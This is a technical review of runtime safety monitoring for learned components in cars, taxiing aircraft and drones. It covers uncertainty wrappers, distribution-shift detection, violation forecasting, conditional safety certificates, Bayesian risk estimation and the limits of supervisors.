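A strange image doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so estimating the chance of an error directly is often more useful. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering introduced *uncertainty wrappers* for this purpose in 2019. A wrapper is software that surrounds a trained network and passes on each output with an estimate of how likely that output is to be wrong. It bases the estimate on conditions such as darkness, rain or a dirty lens, and doesn't use any information about the network's internal workings.

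Engineers build the main part as a decision tree. They take images with known answers, record the circumstances of each and let an algorithm find the questions that best separate the network's reliable answers from its unreliable ones. The first question might be whether it is dark, and the next whether it is raining. Each path through the tree ends in a group of similar cases. The engineers then count the network's errors in each group on a fresh set of images.

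The detector in the earlier example missed 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, or about 0.6% overall. Without a wrapper, the planner might use 0.6% at all times. Suppose the fresh images include 2,000 pedestrians at night and the network misses 100 of them. The measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher than in this sample, so the wrapper reports an upper limit, which is about 6% at 99% confidence. A group of 460 cases with no errors gets a limit of 1%, because so few cases can't support a lower one.

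A second part of the wrapper estimates how likely it is that the network is being used in the conditions it was built for. If the upper limit on errors is 6% and the chance of being within those conditions is 90%, the wrapper multiplies 0.94 by 0.90 and reports a 15% chance of error. This estimate is conservative because it counts every answer outside the intended conditions as wrong.

The guarantee is that, with the stated confidence, the average error rate in a group is no higher than the reported limit, provided that cases on the road resemble those in the engineers' sample. Risk can vary widely within a group. A person half hidden by a van on a dry afternoon falls into the same group as a person standing in full view, unless the engineers included a measure of how much of the scene is hidden. The wrapper also depends on the sensors that measure the circumstances. If a faulty rain sensor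 reports dry weather during rain, the wrapper uses the wrong group.

The wrapper can attach an error estimate to an object the network reports, such as a lamp post, but it has nothing to attach one to when the network misses a pedestrian entirely. Engineers can instead estimate the chance that the network has missed someone anywhere in the scene. That estimate could justify a lower speed at night, but it doesn't indicate where that person might be.

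### Comparing field data with training data

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat at the University of Hull and his colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates whether a classifier is still operating in the conditions it was trained on. It collects recent inputs in a buffer and measures the *statistical distance* between the whole buffer and the training data. A small distance suggests that the accuracy measured during development still applies. If the distance is moderate, the system can collect more data before deciding, and if it is large, a human can take over.

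One such distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, works as follows. For any value x of some feature, such as an image's brightness, let F(x) be the share of training images with that value or less, and let G(x) be the same share among the images in the buffer. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

Suppose 20% of the training images have a brightness of 50 or less, but 65% of the last 400 images do. If no other brightness level gives a larger gap between the two shares, D is 0.45. With a very large training set and 400 independent images from the same conditions, D would exceed about 0.07 only 5% of the time, so the light has clearly changed. Other distance measures also account for how far the values have moved, or give more weight to rare extremes. Brightness alone misses most changes in what the images show, so engineers can use the values inside a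 network as features instead.

The method's statistical guarantee holds only if the images in the buffer are independent. At 20 frames per second, 400 frames cover 20 seconds on one street, while the training images come from many streets. The distance may be large just because all 400 frames show the same brick wall. Taking one image every few seconds reduces this problem but makes the monitor slower to respond.

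Even a correct alarm shows only that conditions have changed, and the network may still work well. The method is also insensitive to individual images, since replacing one ordinary image out of 400 with an image of a child changes G(x) by at most 1/400. SafeML can therefore help a car detect that it has driven into fog, but it can't warn about one misread pedestrian in the 1.2 seconds before the brakes must engage.

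### Forecasting a safety violation

Many of a learned component's errors have no effect on safety. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keeps a safe distance. In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), a car mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and correctly stops. An alarm for every wrong output would interrupt the car in both cases. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand instead forecast whether the whole system is about to violate a safety requirement.

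Their main example is an aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. They define a safety metric,

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5,

which is negative while the aircraft is safe. A forecasting network receives the last 9 seconds of this metric and of the steering network's outputs, together with facts such as the time of day and the cloud cover. It predicts the metric for the next 3 seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over.

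The forecast is a range of possible values. Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the line, so y is −1.2. The middle forecast might be −0.4, which is safe, while the 99.5% forecast, which y should exceed only once in 200 cases, might be +0.3. A monitor that uses the 99.5% forecast would then raise an alarm. It predicts more violations than one that uses the middle forecast, but it also raises more false alarms.

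Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxi runs of about 200 seconds each. They also used 175 short recordings of a simulated car keeping its lane, where the forecasting network received only 3 seconds of history. They compared four forecasting networks. One of them, DeepAR, predicts one second at a time and uses each prediction to make the next, while the other three predict all the seconds at once. The table shows the results for the 99.5% forecast. The first number in each cell is *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct, and the second is *recall*, the share of violations that the monitor predicted.

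| Forecasting network | Aircraft: within 5 m of the line | Aircraft: heading within 5° | Car: within 5 m of the lane's centreline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seq2Seq | 97% / 97% | 26% / 56% | 51% / 96% |
| DeepAR | 71% / 100% | 12% / 75% | 61% / 91% |
| MQCNN | 96% / 98% | 25% / 74% | 46% / 99% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 92% / 100% | 31% / 93% | 61% / 99% |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer had the best balance of recall and precision in all three tests when the researchers gave recall more weight. It needed about 2 milliseconds per forecast, fast enough to run between two steering commands. But about 70% of its alarms for the aircraft's heading were false. Using the middle forecast reduced that to 20%, but the model then predicted only 62% of the violations. Accuracy also generally fell when the researchers extended the forecast from 3 seconds to 12.

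The near-perfect results for distance are less impressive than they look. In many runs, the steering network followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. Once an aircraft is 6 metres off and rolling parallel to the centreline, it is easy to predict that it will still be too far away in 3 seconds. The forecasting networks were also trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the last fifth, so the results don't show how well they predict a new run. The monitor also needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, for example from satellite navigation. A car that has misidentified a pedestrian has no comparable source for the correct answer.

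These forecasts carry no mathematical guarantee. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) obtain one under certain conditions by learning a *hidden Markov model* of the system. Such a model lists the states the system can be in, the probabilities of moving between them and the sensor readings each state is likely to produce. The monitor receives only the readings and uses them to work out which states are probable and how likely they are to lead to a violation within a set number of steps.

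Skurka and colleagues replace each probability of moving between states with a range. Suppose an aircraft is about to land and a truck is waiting beside the runway. The truck drives onto the runway in 4 of 20 simulations. An ordinary model would use 20%, but with so little data, the model with ranges might allow anything from 8% to 40% (invented numbers). The monitor picks whichever values in the ranges give the highest risk. The ranges narrow with more simulations.

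If the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, this monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor given the true probabilities and the same sensor readings. With unlimited data, it converges on the ideal monitor if the model contains the right states. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong when the readings are misleading.

In a test with two robots, one trying to avoid the other, the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the model with ranges almost never did. The model with ranges did underestimate some risks in a simple board game when Skurka and colleagues left out part of the game's state. Scale is the larger obstacle. For a landing model with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors gave estimates far from the ideal, and learning for a model with 21,520 states, still far fewer than a city street has, didn't finish within 12 hours.

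### NASA's runway monitor

A NASA project on the same taxiing task uses extensive analysis before operation to set simple rules for use on board. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes the project's two tools, SYSAI, which analyses the system statistically during development, and R2U2, which checks rules while the aircraft moves.

SYSAI runs the aircraft in a flight simulator under varied conditions and builds a statistical model of when the aircraft stays safe. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI can't try every combination of conditions. It uses the model to choose the next run, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where another result is most informative.

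This analysis found that the steering network, which had trained only on images from 9 in the morning, performed satisfactorily only between about 9am and 1pm. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3pm the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. SYSAI also simulated a speck of dirt at different points on the camera lens. The speck did no harm in many places, but it could make the steering fail when it appeared near the horizon or the front wheel.

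Engineers turn such findings into rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time. One rule states that an aircraft already near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing further right for 10 seconds:

not H[10 s](cte > θ and he > 0).

Here cte is the distance to the right of the centreline, he is the heading error to the right, θ is a threshold, and H[10 s] means "throughout the last 10 seconds". R2U2 checks rules like this either once or ten times a second. Because the condition must hold for the whole period, a single bad reading doesn't cause an alarm. Another rule tolerates an implausible heading for up to 2 seconds.

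*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the list to more than 25 rules. Some require that the network's outputs not freeze or jump, and that the aircraft not weave from side to side. Rules about failures, such as a blocked camera, can come from a fault tree or an FMEA. Another rule allows taxiing only between 9am and 2:30pm, although the paper's statistical analysis shows performance dropping after 2pm.

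He and Schumann also use the findings to choose between two steering networks. The first performs better overall, but the second is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. If dirt appears in a region where the first network tends to fail, R2U2 switches to the second. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over. Another rule limits how often the system may switch between components.

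R2U2 can reliably check whether the recorded signals satisfy a rule. Whether satisfying the rule indicates that the aircraft is safe depends on the simulator, the conditions that engineers chose to vary and the thresholds they derived. He and Schumann describe the second network as safe to use once R2U2 has selected it, but they base that conclusion on simulation statistics rather than a proof.

Several rules also use the steering network's estimate of the aircraft's position. If the network followed an imaginary line 6 metres to the right of the real centreline, as in the simulations by Sharifi and colleagues, it would report that the aircraft was close to the centreline, and the rule about the right edge would raise no alarm. Satellite navigation gives He and Schumann a second source of position, but they don't treat its measurements as verified.

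## The case for assessing risk while the system operates

He and Schumann's rules let the aircraft taxi only between 9am and 2:30pm, because after that its own shadow falls across the runway. Engineers fixed these hours in advance, and they don't change with the weather, so the aircraft must also stop at 3pm on an overcast day, when it casts hardly any shadow.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institutes IESE and IKS and at Vanderbilt University want machines to do part of the safety analysis on board. In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as planning for the worst case in the current situation instead of the worst case across all possible situations. A car on a dry street would not have to drive as if the street were slippery.

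### A loop with two assessments

Schneider and colleagues at IESE call this approach *dynamic risk management* and compare it to the way people handle dangerous machines. It is a loop that runs continuously. For a car on a street with parked cars, the steps might be:

1. *Monitor.* The car collects information about its surroundings, such as rain and parked cars, and about itself, such as the condition of its sensors and brakes.
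2. *Analyse.* It estimates how dangerous the situation and its own plans are, and works out what it can still do safely.
3. *Plan.* It looks for the speed and distances that give the best performance at an acceptable risk.
4. *Act.* It passes these limits to the software that drives.

The analysis has two parts. *Dynamic risk assessment* estimates how dangerous the situation is, for example when children are leaving a nearby school. *Dynamic capability assessment* works out what the car can safely do now, for example with a worn brake or a dirty camera.

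Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, shows how part of a conventional hazard analysis could move on board. Suppose a fault makes a car's cruise control accelerate by itself. Under ISO 26262, this hazard receives integrity level C when the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing in a city, but only B on a motorway. Engineers today apply the stricter level everywhere. Trapp would have the car estimate how likely it is to be in each setting and grade the hazard as it drives. The new grade can help the car decide whether to keep using a function after a fault, although it can't change how carefully engineers developed the software. Schneider and colleagues, for example, would let a system tolerate some faults when they currently pose little risk.

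The loop can also adjust an existing safety rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017, defines a minimum distance to the car in front from both cars' speeds and braking abilities. Developers normally fix the braking values and reaction time in advance. Schneider and colleagues note that human drivers often break the resulting limits in ordinary traffic, so a car that obeys them may drive too cautiously. They propose letting the car adjust these values to suit the situation.

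A fixed rule can also be too lax. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) gives the example of a car following another on a motorway at the distance RSS requires. The car in front suddenly changes lanes to avoid a broken-down truck. The RSS distance is short because the car in front would also need some distance to stop, but the truck is already standing still. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with equally good brakes and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the required gap is only about 15 metres, while the following car needs 79 metres to stop for the truck if it brakes at 7 m/s². A system that took the wider traffic situation into account could have slowed down earlier.

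### Certificates with conditions

*Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018) applied an early version of this framework to a single car. The analysis is harder when machines from different manufacturers work together, because nobody has analysed the combination in advance.

A round baler is a machine that a tractor pulls across a field to roll cut hay into bales. With a system called tractor implement management, the baler can control the tractor's speed and steering. It uses data from the tractor and from other companies' sensors, such as a scanner that locates the rows of hay, but the baler's manufacturer doesn't know how reliable any of this data is. If the tractor accelerates or turns unexpectedly, it could injure someone.

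IESE's answer is the *conditional safety certificate*, or ConSert. Each machine carries a certificate listing the safety *guarantees* it can give and the *demands* that other machines must meet first. It may also require *runtime evidence*, which is a fact that the machine checks during operation. Safety experts examine the argument behind each certificate before the machine goes on sale. The baler's certificate might contain this guarantee (the speeds, distances and checks here are invented):

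```
Baler guarantees safe automatic baling up to 12 km/h
  AND
  |-- Tractor guarantees no unwanted acceleration or steering
  |     AND
  |     |-- Speed sensors agree                     true
  |     |-- Steering sensors agree                  true
  |-- Scanner guarantees position of hay within 10 cm
        AND
        |-- Scanner passes its self-test            true
        |-- Lens is clean                           false
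```

The machines evaluate this from the leaves up. Both of the tractor's checks are true, so it gives its guarantee. The scanner can't give the one shown because its lens is dirty, so the baler can't guarantee safe baling at 12 km/h. Suppose the baler's certificate also contains a guarantee for 6 km/h, which requires the position of the hay only to within 30 centimetres, and the scanner can guarantee that even with a dirty lens. The baler then limits the tractor to 6 km/h until the farmer cleans the lens. Without ConSerts, the manufacturer would have to limit every combination of machines to the speed that is safe with the worst combination, or forbid automatic baling.

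The baler is at the top because its application controls the others, and Schneider and colleagues assume that manufacturers have agreed to make that application responsible for the safety of the whole system. The baler's engineers begin with a conventional hazard analysis. They deal with causes inside the baler in the usual way and turn causes outside it into demands. EMC2's *WP6*, from a European research project, lists such outside causes for the tractor's hydraulic valves. For example, a failed sensor could result in no flow when the baler needs it, or flow when it doesn't.

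Reich and colleagues worked out certificates for a platoon of two trucks, in which the second follows the first closely to save fuel. The second truck can guarantee safety at a small gap if the communication delay is below 300 milliseconds, it can measure its own speed reliably, and the speed reported by the first truck is no more than 2 km/h too high. The first truck can guarantee that accuracy while two different methods of measuring its speed both work. If its wheel-speed measurement fails, it can guarantee only 4 km/h, and the second truck has to keep a larger gap. At 80 km/h, with the first truck braking at 9.81 m/s², the extra 2 km/h adds about 1.2 metres to the gap. Adding this distance is much better than giving up the platoon because one sensor failed.

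ConSerts are the part of dynamic risk management closest to established practice. The on-board calculation is simple Boolean logic, and Schneider and colleagues expect developers can build it to a high integrity level without much difficulty. But the certificates cover only the variations engineers foresaw. Each condition in them must also be either true or false, while a car's software may detect a pedestrian with only 80% confidence.

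### Estimating what others will do

A pedestrian waiting at a crossing may be a sign that the car in front is about to brake, which its speed and distance don't show. IESE's SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), which Reich and Trapp introduced in 2020, is designed to use such clues to assess risk. It mainly uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Engineers build the network before operation, and the car updates the probabilities with what it observes.

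Take a small network with invented numbers. A pedestrian is waiting at 10% of crossings. The car in front brakes in 60% of cases if someone is waiting and in 5% if nobody is. Before the car has observed anything, the chance that the car in front will brake is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105.

The car's detector reports 90% of waiting pedestrians, and reports one at 5% of empty crossings. Suppose it now reports a pedestrian. The chance that someone is really waiting is

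(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

The chance that the car in front will brake is then 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 42%. The car behind can increase its distance before the brake lights come on. If the detector reports nobody, the chance falls to about 6%.

The network can also account for a weak detector. If darkness reduces the share of pedestrians the detector reports from 90% to 50%, an empty report is weaker evidence that no pedestrian is there, and the chance of braking rises from 6% to 8%. An uncertainty wrapper could supply the lower detection rate.

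Reich and Wellstein turned the idea into open-source software that identifies the type of situation, infers what other road users intend, generates their possible paths and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake.

The same kind of reasoning could help with the pedestrian between the parked cars. A nearby school and the time of day could raise the estimated chance that someone will step out, and the car could slow down before anyone is visible. That would give it more time even if the perception network later missed the person. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, from RRLab, a robotics lab at a German university, describes a project to bring such models to commercial vehicles in pedestrian zones, where a vehicle that always assumes the worst about the people around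 it can hardly operate.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the network. If the network assumes that drivers brake for 60% of waiting pedestrians, the car will underestimate the risk in a city where they brake for 90%. Schneider and colleagues also list two unsolved problems: identifying the factors that matter and setting the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### From a bow-tie diagram to a collision rate

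Vanderbilt's method, ReSonAte, calculates how often an accident would happen under the present conditions. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from a *bow-tie diagram*, which safety engineers already use. It has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right. Between them are *barriers*, which can stop one event from leading to the next. For a driverless car, the diagram looks like this:

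```
Pedestrian crosses --[learned driver]--+

+-- Unsafe approach --[emergency brake]-- Collision
Vehicle in path -----[learned driver]--+
```

The learned driver normally slows for pedestrians and vehicles. If it doesn't, the car approaches them at an unsafe speed, and a radar-based emergency brake should stop the car.

Engineers usually give each barrier one fixed probability of success. In ReSonAte, the probability depends on the state *s*, which includes the weather, any faults and the readings of the monitors. If the threats occur at rates R₁ and R₂, and the barriers succeed with probabilities b₁, b₂ and b₃, the collision rate is

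R(s) = [R₁(s)(1 − b₁(s)) + R₂(s)(1 − b₂(s))] × (1 − b₃(s)).

Suppose a pedestrian crosses once a minute and a vehicle blocks the path twice a minute. With invented failure probabilities, the rates might be:

| Conditions | Learned driver fails | Emergency brake fails | Unsafe approaches per minute | Collisions per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 2% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Blurred camera | 20% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.03 |
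| Blurred camera and heavy rain | 20% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 |

At a collision rate *R*, the chance of at least one collision in time *t* is 1 − e^(−*Rt*), which is about 16% over one minute in the worst of these conditions. The car could slow down or stop when *R* exceeds a limit.

The probabilities come from simulation. If a barrier fails in *k* out of *n* simulated encounters under some condition, Hartsell and colleagues estimate its failure probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For example, 3 failures in 48 encounters with a blurred camera give an estimate of 4/50, or 8%. They estimate the effect of each condition separately and then combine the results. This requires far fewer simulations than testing every combination, but it assumes that the conditions don't interact. If a camera is both blurred and partly covered, the barrier may fail more often than the combined estimate predicts.

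Calculating the rate for the current state avoids part of the problem with redundant networks, where darkness raises both miss rates at once. The formula still assumes that the barriers fail independently within each state. The problem returns when the state is uncertain, because Hartsell and colleagues' general formula multiplies an average rate of unsafe approaches by an average failure probability of the brake. If the car spent half its time in the table's clear conditions and half in its worst, the true average would be about 0.09 collisions per minute, but multiplying the averages gives 0.06. In their experiments, Hartsell and colleagues treat the environmental conditions as known.

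They tested the method in CARLA. They used 300 simulated scenarios to estimate how well the learned driver avoids other vehicles, and assumed that it avoids pedestrians equally well. Then they drove the car through 46 other scenes with varying cloud and rain, adding faults such as blurred, partly covered or overexposed cameras. This gave 608 results to compare with the estimates.

Hartsell and colleagues compared their changing estimates of a car's collision rate with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the car's average. This favoured the fixed rate, because nobody could have known the average beforehand. The changing estimates still fitted the collisions better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The difference of 30.9 is strong evidence that the estimates contain useful information. But over 608 runs, the changing estimates made the outcome of a typical run only about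 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. The gain is small partly because of chance, since even a perfect estimate of the rate can't predict individual collisions. The method also overestimated the risk when its estimate exceeded one collision per minute.

Failure probabilities would be much harder to estimate for a car safe enough to sell than for one that crashes almost every minute, because random simulations would produce hardly any collisions. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest searching deliberately for dangerous combinations of conditions.

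The risk calculation took an average of 0.3 milliseconds. But it needs readings from the monitors, which raised the time for each cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds, mainly because of a network that checks for unusual images. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3 metres in 217 milliseconds. Hartsell and colleagues write that such systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds, so the monitors would have to become much faster or run alongside the driving software without delaying it.

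The method was also tried on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When one thruster lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. It fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. These estimates had not yet been checked against a large number of simulated collisions.

### Fault trees and safety cases in operation

Fault trees can also run on board. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) adds a layer of observable symptoms below the basic events of a drone's fault tree. The probability of battery failure depends on the battery's charge, that of processor failure on the processor's temperature, and that of propulsion failure on the state of the motors. The drone measures these symptoms in flight and recalculates the probability of the top event.

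For the processor, they use a standard formula for the effect of heat on electronics. If the mean time to failure is M at a reference temperature T₀, then at temperature T it is

M × e^(−(E/k)(1/T₀ − 1/T)),

where temperatures are in kelvin, E is an energy that depends on the type of failure and k is Boltzmann's constant. With their values, a processor that lasts an average of 1,000 hours at 29°C would last about 190 hours at 80°C. For the motors, they use a model that lists the possible combinations of working and failed motors. If one motor fails, the calculation starts again from that state.

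They applied the method to a commercial drone that finds electricity poles with a camera, using records from the drone and simulated faults. In the test, the battery's charge fell suddenly from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds, and the processor began to overheat after 400 seconds. After 500 seconds, the estimated failure probability passed 0.9, the limit at which the drone was to make an emergency landing.

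A limit of 0.9 seems far too high for a machine that flies over people. It's also unclear what the number means, because Aslansefat and colleagues assume a mission of about 800 hours in their calculation, although the inspection takes 750 seconds. In 750 seconds, even a processor with a mean time to failure of 190 hours has only about a 0.1% chance of failing. They leave the choice of a suitable limit to safety experts, and assume that the monitoring never fails.

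This work has gone furthest outside simulation with drones. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, combined SafeDrones, SINADRA, SafeML and ConSerts on three search-and-rescue drones. They tested the drones in the field and in simulation with staged faults. Each drone's ConSert used the drone's navigation accuracy and estimated reliability to decide whether it should continue, hold its position, return to base or land. Another ConSert then decided whether the remaining drones could finish the mission.

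In one test, a drone's battery dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the new system, the drone returned to base for a replacement, and its availability was 80%. With the system, it kept flying until its estimated failure probability reached 0.9, by which time the mission was complete, and its availability was 91%. The improvement came from accepting more risk after a fault. To show that the added risk was justified, the researchers would need to know how often drones in that condition crash.

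In another test, the software's uncertainty about its search for people was above 90% at high altitude, so the drones descended. The uncertainty fell to about 75% and the search reached 99.8% accuracy, so the uncertainty clearly isn't the probability of an error here. It may still be useful as a signal to fly lower, but a Bayesian network couldn't use it directly as the probability of missing someone.

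The evidence for cars is more limited. ReSonAte and the published SINADRA demonstration used simulated cars, and Reich and colleagues' platoon study designed the certificates without reporting a road trial. *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers* reports that a car overtaking on a motorway could perform better, at acceptable risk, if it estimated the effect of unreliable wireless messages while driving. According to Schneider and colleagues, researchers have also applied SINADRA models to a smart logistics system.

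A safety case can change during operation too. In a *dynamic safety case*, software checks whether the assumptions in the argument still hold. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases in Support of Run-Time Safety* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument into modules that match the parts of the system. If a factory robot starts using a different distance sensor, the software replaces the sensor's module and checks the whole argument again. An earlier method, ENTRUST, verifies every safety requirement again after each change, which Mirzaei and colleagues consider too slow for systems that must adapt quickly. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents tools that automatically evaluate a safety case during development and operation, and applies them to an underwater vehicle.

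Such an argument can use ReSonAte's estimates. If the estimated collision rate exceeds the acceptable limit, the claim that the risk is acceptable becomes false, and the car stops or the underwater vehicle surfaces. Software can check a claim like this by comparing two numbers, but it can't check that engineers identified all the hazards, so that part of the safety case still depends on the original analysis.

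Ruchkin and colleagues would keep the original proofs and monitor the assumptions behind them. They begin by working out which assumptions matter in each situation. The safety proof for their underwater vehicle always depends on the vehicle responding to commands as the model predicts, and on its distance and heading readings for the pipeline staying within the fixed error bound. If it has detected no obstacle, the proof also requires that it hasn't missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, the error in the measured distance matters instead. (Their printed formula mistakenly swaps missed obstacles and false alarms between the two situations, but their explanation is clear.)

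A monitor then estimates the probability that each relevant assumption holds, and the system combines the results. Multiplying them would be wrong, because murky water can violate several assumptions at once. If four assumptions each hold with a probability of 95%, the chance that all four hold is 81% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 80% to 95% if they aren't. The combined probability is a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe, since a vehicle may avoid an accident even when an assumption fails. The proposal is a position paper, and it leaves open what the vehicle should do when confidence drops.

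### When the car overestimates its brakes

The hardest test for this approach is an estimate that makes the car less cautious. In the earlier speed example, a car that can see 30 metres ahead may drive at 17.3 m/s instead of 12 m/s if it estimates that it can brake at 7 m/s² rather than 3 m/s². If wet leaves on the street limit braking to 3 m/s², the car needs about 58 metres to stop from the higher speed.

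If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car brakes and its wheels immediately begin to slip. The slip reveals the error in the estimate, but by then no fallback can stop the car in time. A Simplex supervisor using the same estimate wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have treated 17.3 m/s as a safe speed.

The estimate therefore has to be extremely reliable. If 5% of streets are slippery and the car mistakes 1% of those for dry ones, it drives too fast on one street in 2,000. To reduce that to one in a million, it could misjudge only one slippery street in 50,000. A car that always assumes 3 m/s² doesn't make this kind of error.

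Reich and colleagues accept a strict condition that addresses this. If a monitor replaces a worst-case value, engineers must develop it to the integrity level the hazard requires, which is D for the platoon. The monitor must also give a safe bound rather than a best guess. If evidence of that quality shows that the road allows at least 5 m/s², the car may drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), which is still clearly faster than 43 km/h. But a learned component that judges the road from camera images would be hard to develop to level D, for the same reasons as the pedestrian detector.

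Schneider and colleagues have a more general reply. They would keep a conventional "last layer of defense", simple enough for engineers to verify, beneath the runtime reasoning, so that safety doesn't depend on the reasoning alone. The more intelligent layers should work so well that the car hardly ever needs the last one.

Trapp proposes a version with two players. The *safety player*'s only goal is to prevent accidents. The *counter-player*'s goal is to make the car as useful as possible while avoiding situations in which the safety player would intervene. The counter-player may use AI and cloud data because it isn't part of the safety-critical path. The safety player sends it an alertness value between 0 and 1, so that the counter-player can change its behaviour before an intervention becomes necessary.

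This arrangement works well when the car misjudges what others will do. If SINADRA underestimates the chance that the car in front will brake, the last layer can still stop the car, as long as the gap is large enough. It doesn't work as well for the slippery street because the last layer also needs a value for the available braking. If it assumes 3 m/s², it limits the car to 12 m/s, and the estimate of 7 m/s² doesn't let the car drive any faster. If it assumes 7 m/s², it can't prevent the collision on wet leaves.

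Trapp's example has the same difficulty. The braking distance falls from 24.1 to 9.6 metres when the safety player assumes the hardest physically possible braking instead of comfortable braking. These distances match a car braking from 50 km/h at 4 and 10 m/s². Tyres can provide 10 m/s² only on a very good dry surface. On a surface that allowed only 3 m/s², the car would need 32 metres to stop, so a safety player that waited until 9.6 metres remained would intervene much too late.

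A last layer therefore protects the car only if its assumptions are sound, and runtime reasoning can then improve performance only within the limits that layer sets. It can still make the ride smoother, prevent unnecessary emergency stops, and make the car more careful than the last layer requires, for example by slowing it down near a school. If the system then wrongly classifies the street as quiet, the car loses the extra caution but keeps the protection of the last layer. The car has no such protection when it drives faster than the worst-case limit, so the evidence for raising the speed must be as reliable as the limit it replaces.

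## Whether a supervisor can detect what the learned component misses

A last layer of protection matters only when every earlier layer has failed, so its overall failure rate is a poor guide to how much protection it adds.

Suppose a learned component misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and its supervisor misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both occur together with a probability of

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

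or 1 hazard in 10 million. Now suppose the supervisor fails in 20% of the cases that the component misses. The joint rate becomes 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000, which is 200 times worse.

Testing the supervisor alone does not show whether it detects the hazards that the component misses. Suppose that out of 100,000 hazards, the component misses 10 and the supervisor misses 100. The supervisor's measured miss rate is 1 in 1,000 whether its 100 misses include 2 of the component's 10 or none of them. Engineers need its miss rate on the hazards that the component misses, and those are rare. If the supervisor detected all of 300 such hazards, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, but collecting those 300 would take about 3 million hazards. A simulator can produce them faster, provided the component fails there for the same reasons as on the road.

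### Shared sensing and missing rules

A supervisor may miss the same hazard as the learned component because of *shared sensing*, meaning that both use information with the same gap, such as an image in which a van hides a pedestrian. Even with accurate information, the supervisor may miss a hazard because nobody wrote a rule against what the machine is about to do.

The supervisor misses every hazard that its rules don't cover. Suppose it detects 999 out of 1,000 hazards that they do cover, but they don't cover a fifth of the hazards the learned component misses. It then misses about 20% of the hazards the component misses, as in the calculation above, and a better sensor would hardly change that.

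The simple supervisor with a verified fallback is the least exposed to gaps in training data, because a detector like the one in Perception Simplex is not trained. Fog can still weaken the detector's lidar and the network's cameras at the same time, and Synergistic Simplex also makes the supervisor depend on the network for the lane estimate. Missing rules are the larger weakness. A supervisor that checks only whether the car can stop before an obstacle will accept a path into a closed lane if the gap between two cones is wide enough to drive through.

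Monitors that watch the learned component itself are more exposed to its sensing failures, since they usually analyse the same image or the component's internal values. Their advantage is that they don't need a separate rule for every danger. An odd arrangement of cones and flashing lights may set off an alarm even if no engineer anticipated it. But the alarm indicates only that the image is unusual, not that the lane is closed.

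Risk assessment during operation is limited by what the detectors report and by which dangers engineers anticipated. SINADRA's Bayesian network starts from the car's detections, and a danger that engineers left out of the network can't affect the estimate. A conditional safety certificate can respond to a scanner that fails its self-test, but not to one that passes and then misses a person. Analysis at design time can at least reveal, before anyone builds the car, that a monitor and the learned component share a camera. But this analysis also supplies the monitors' rules, so any danger the analysts overlook will be missing from every monitor based on their work.

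Adding a different sensor helps with some of these problems. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish between changes in an image's quality and changes in its content. A backup sensor can help when a camera has defective pixels. But if a network has learned only what upright trucks look like, a backup sensor doesn't help it with a truck lying on its side, because the backup records the overturned truck too.

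### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

For years, much of the research on monitoring neural networks focused on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers assumed that networks work well on images like their training data and badly on others, so a monitor that caught the unusual images would catch most of the errors.

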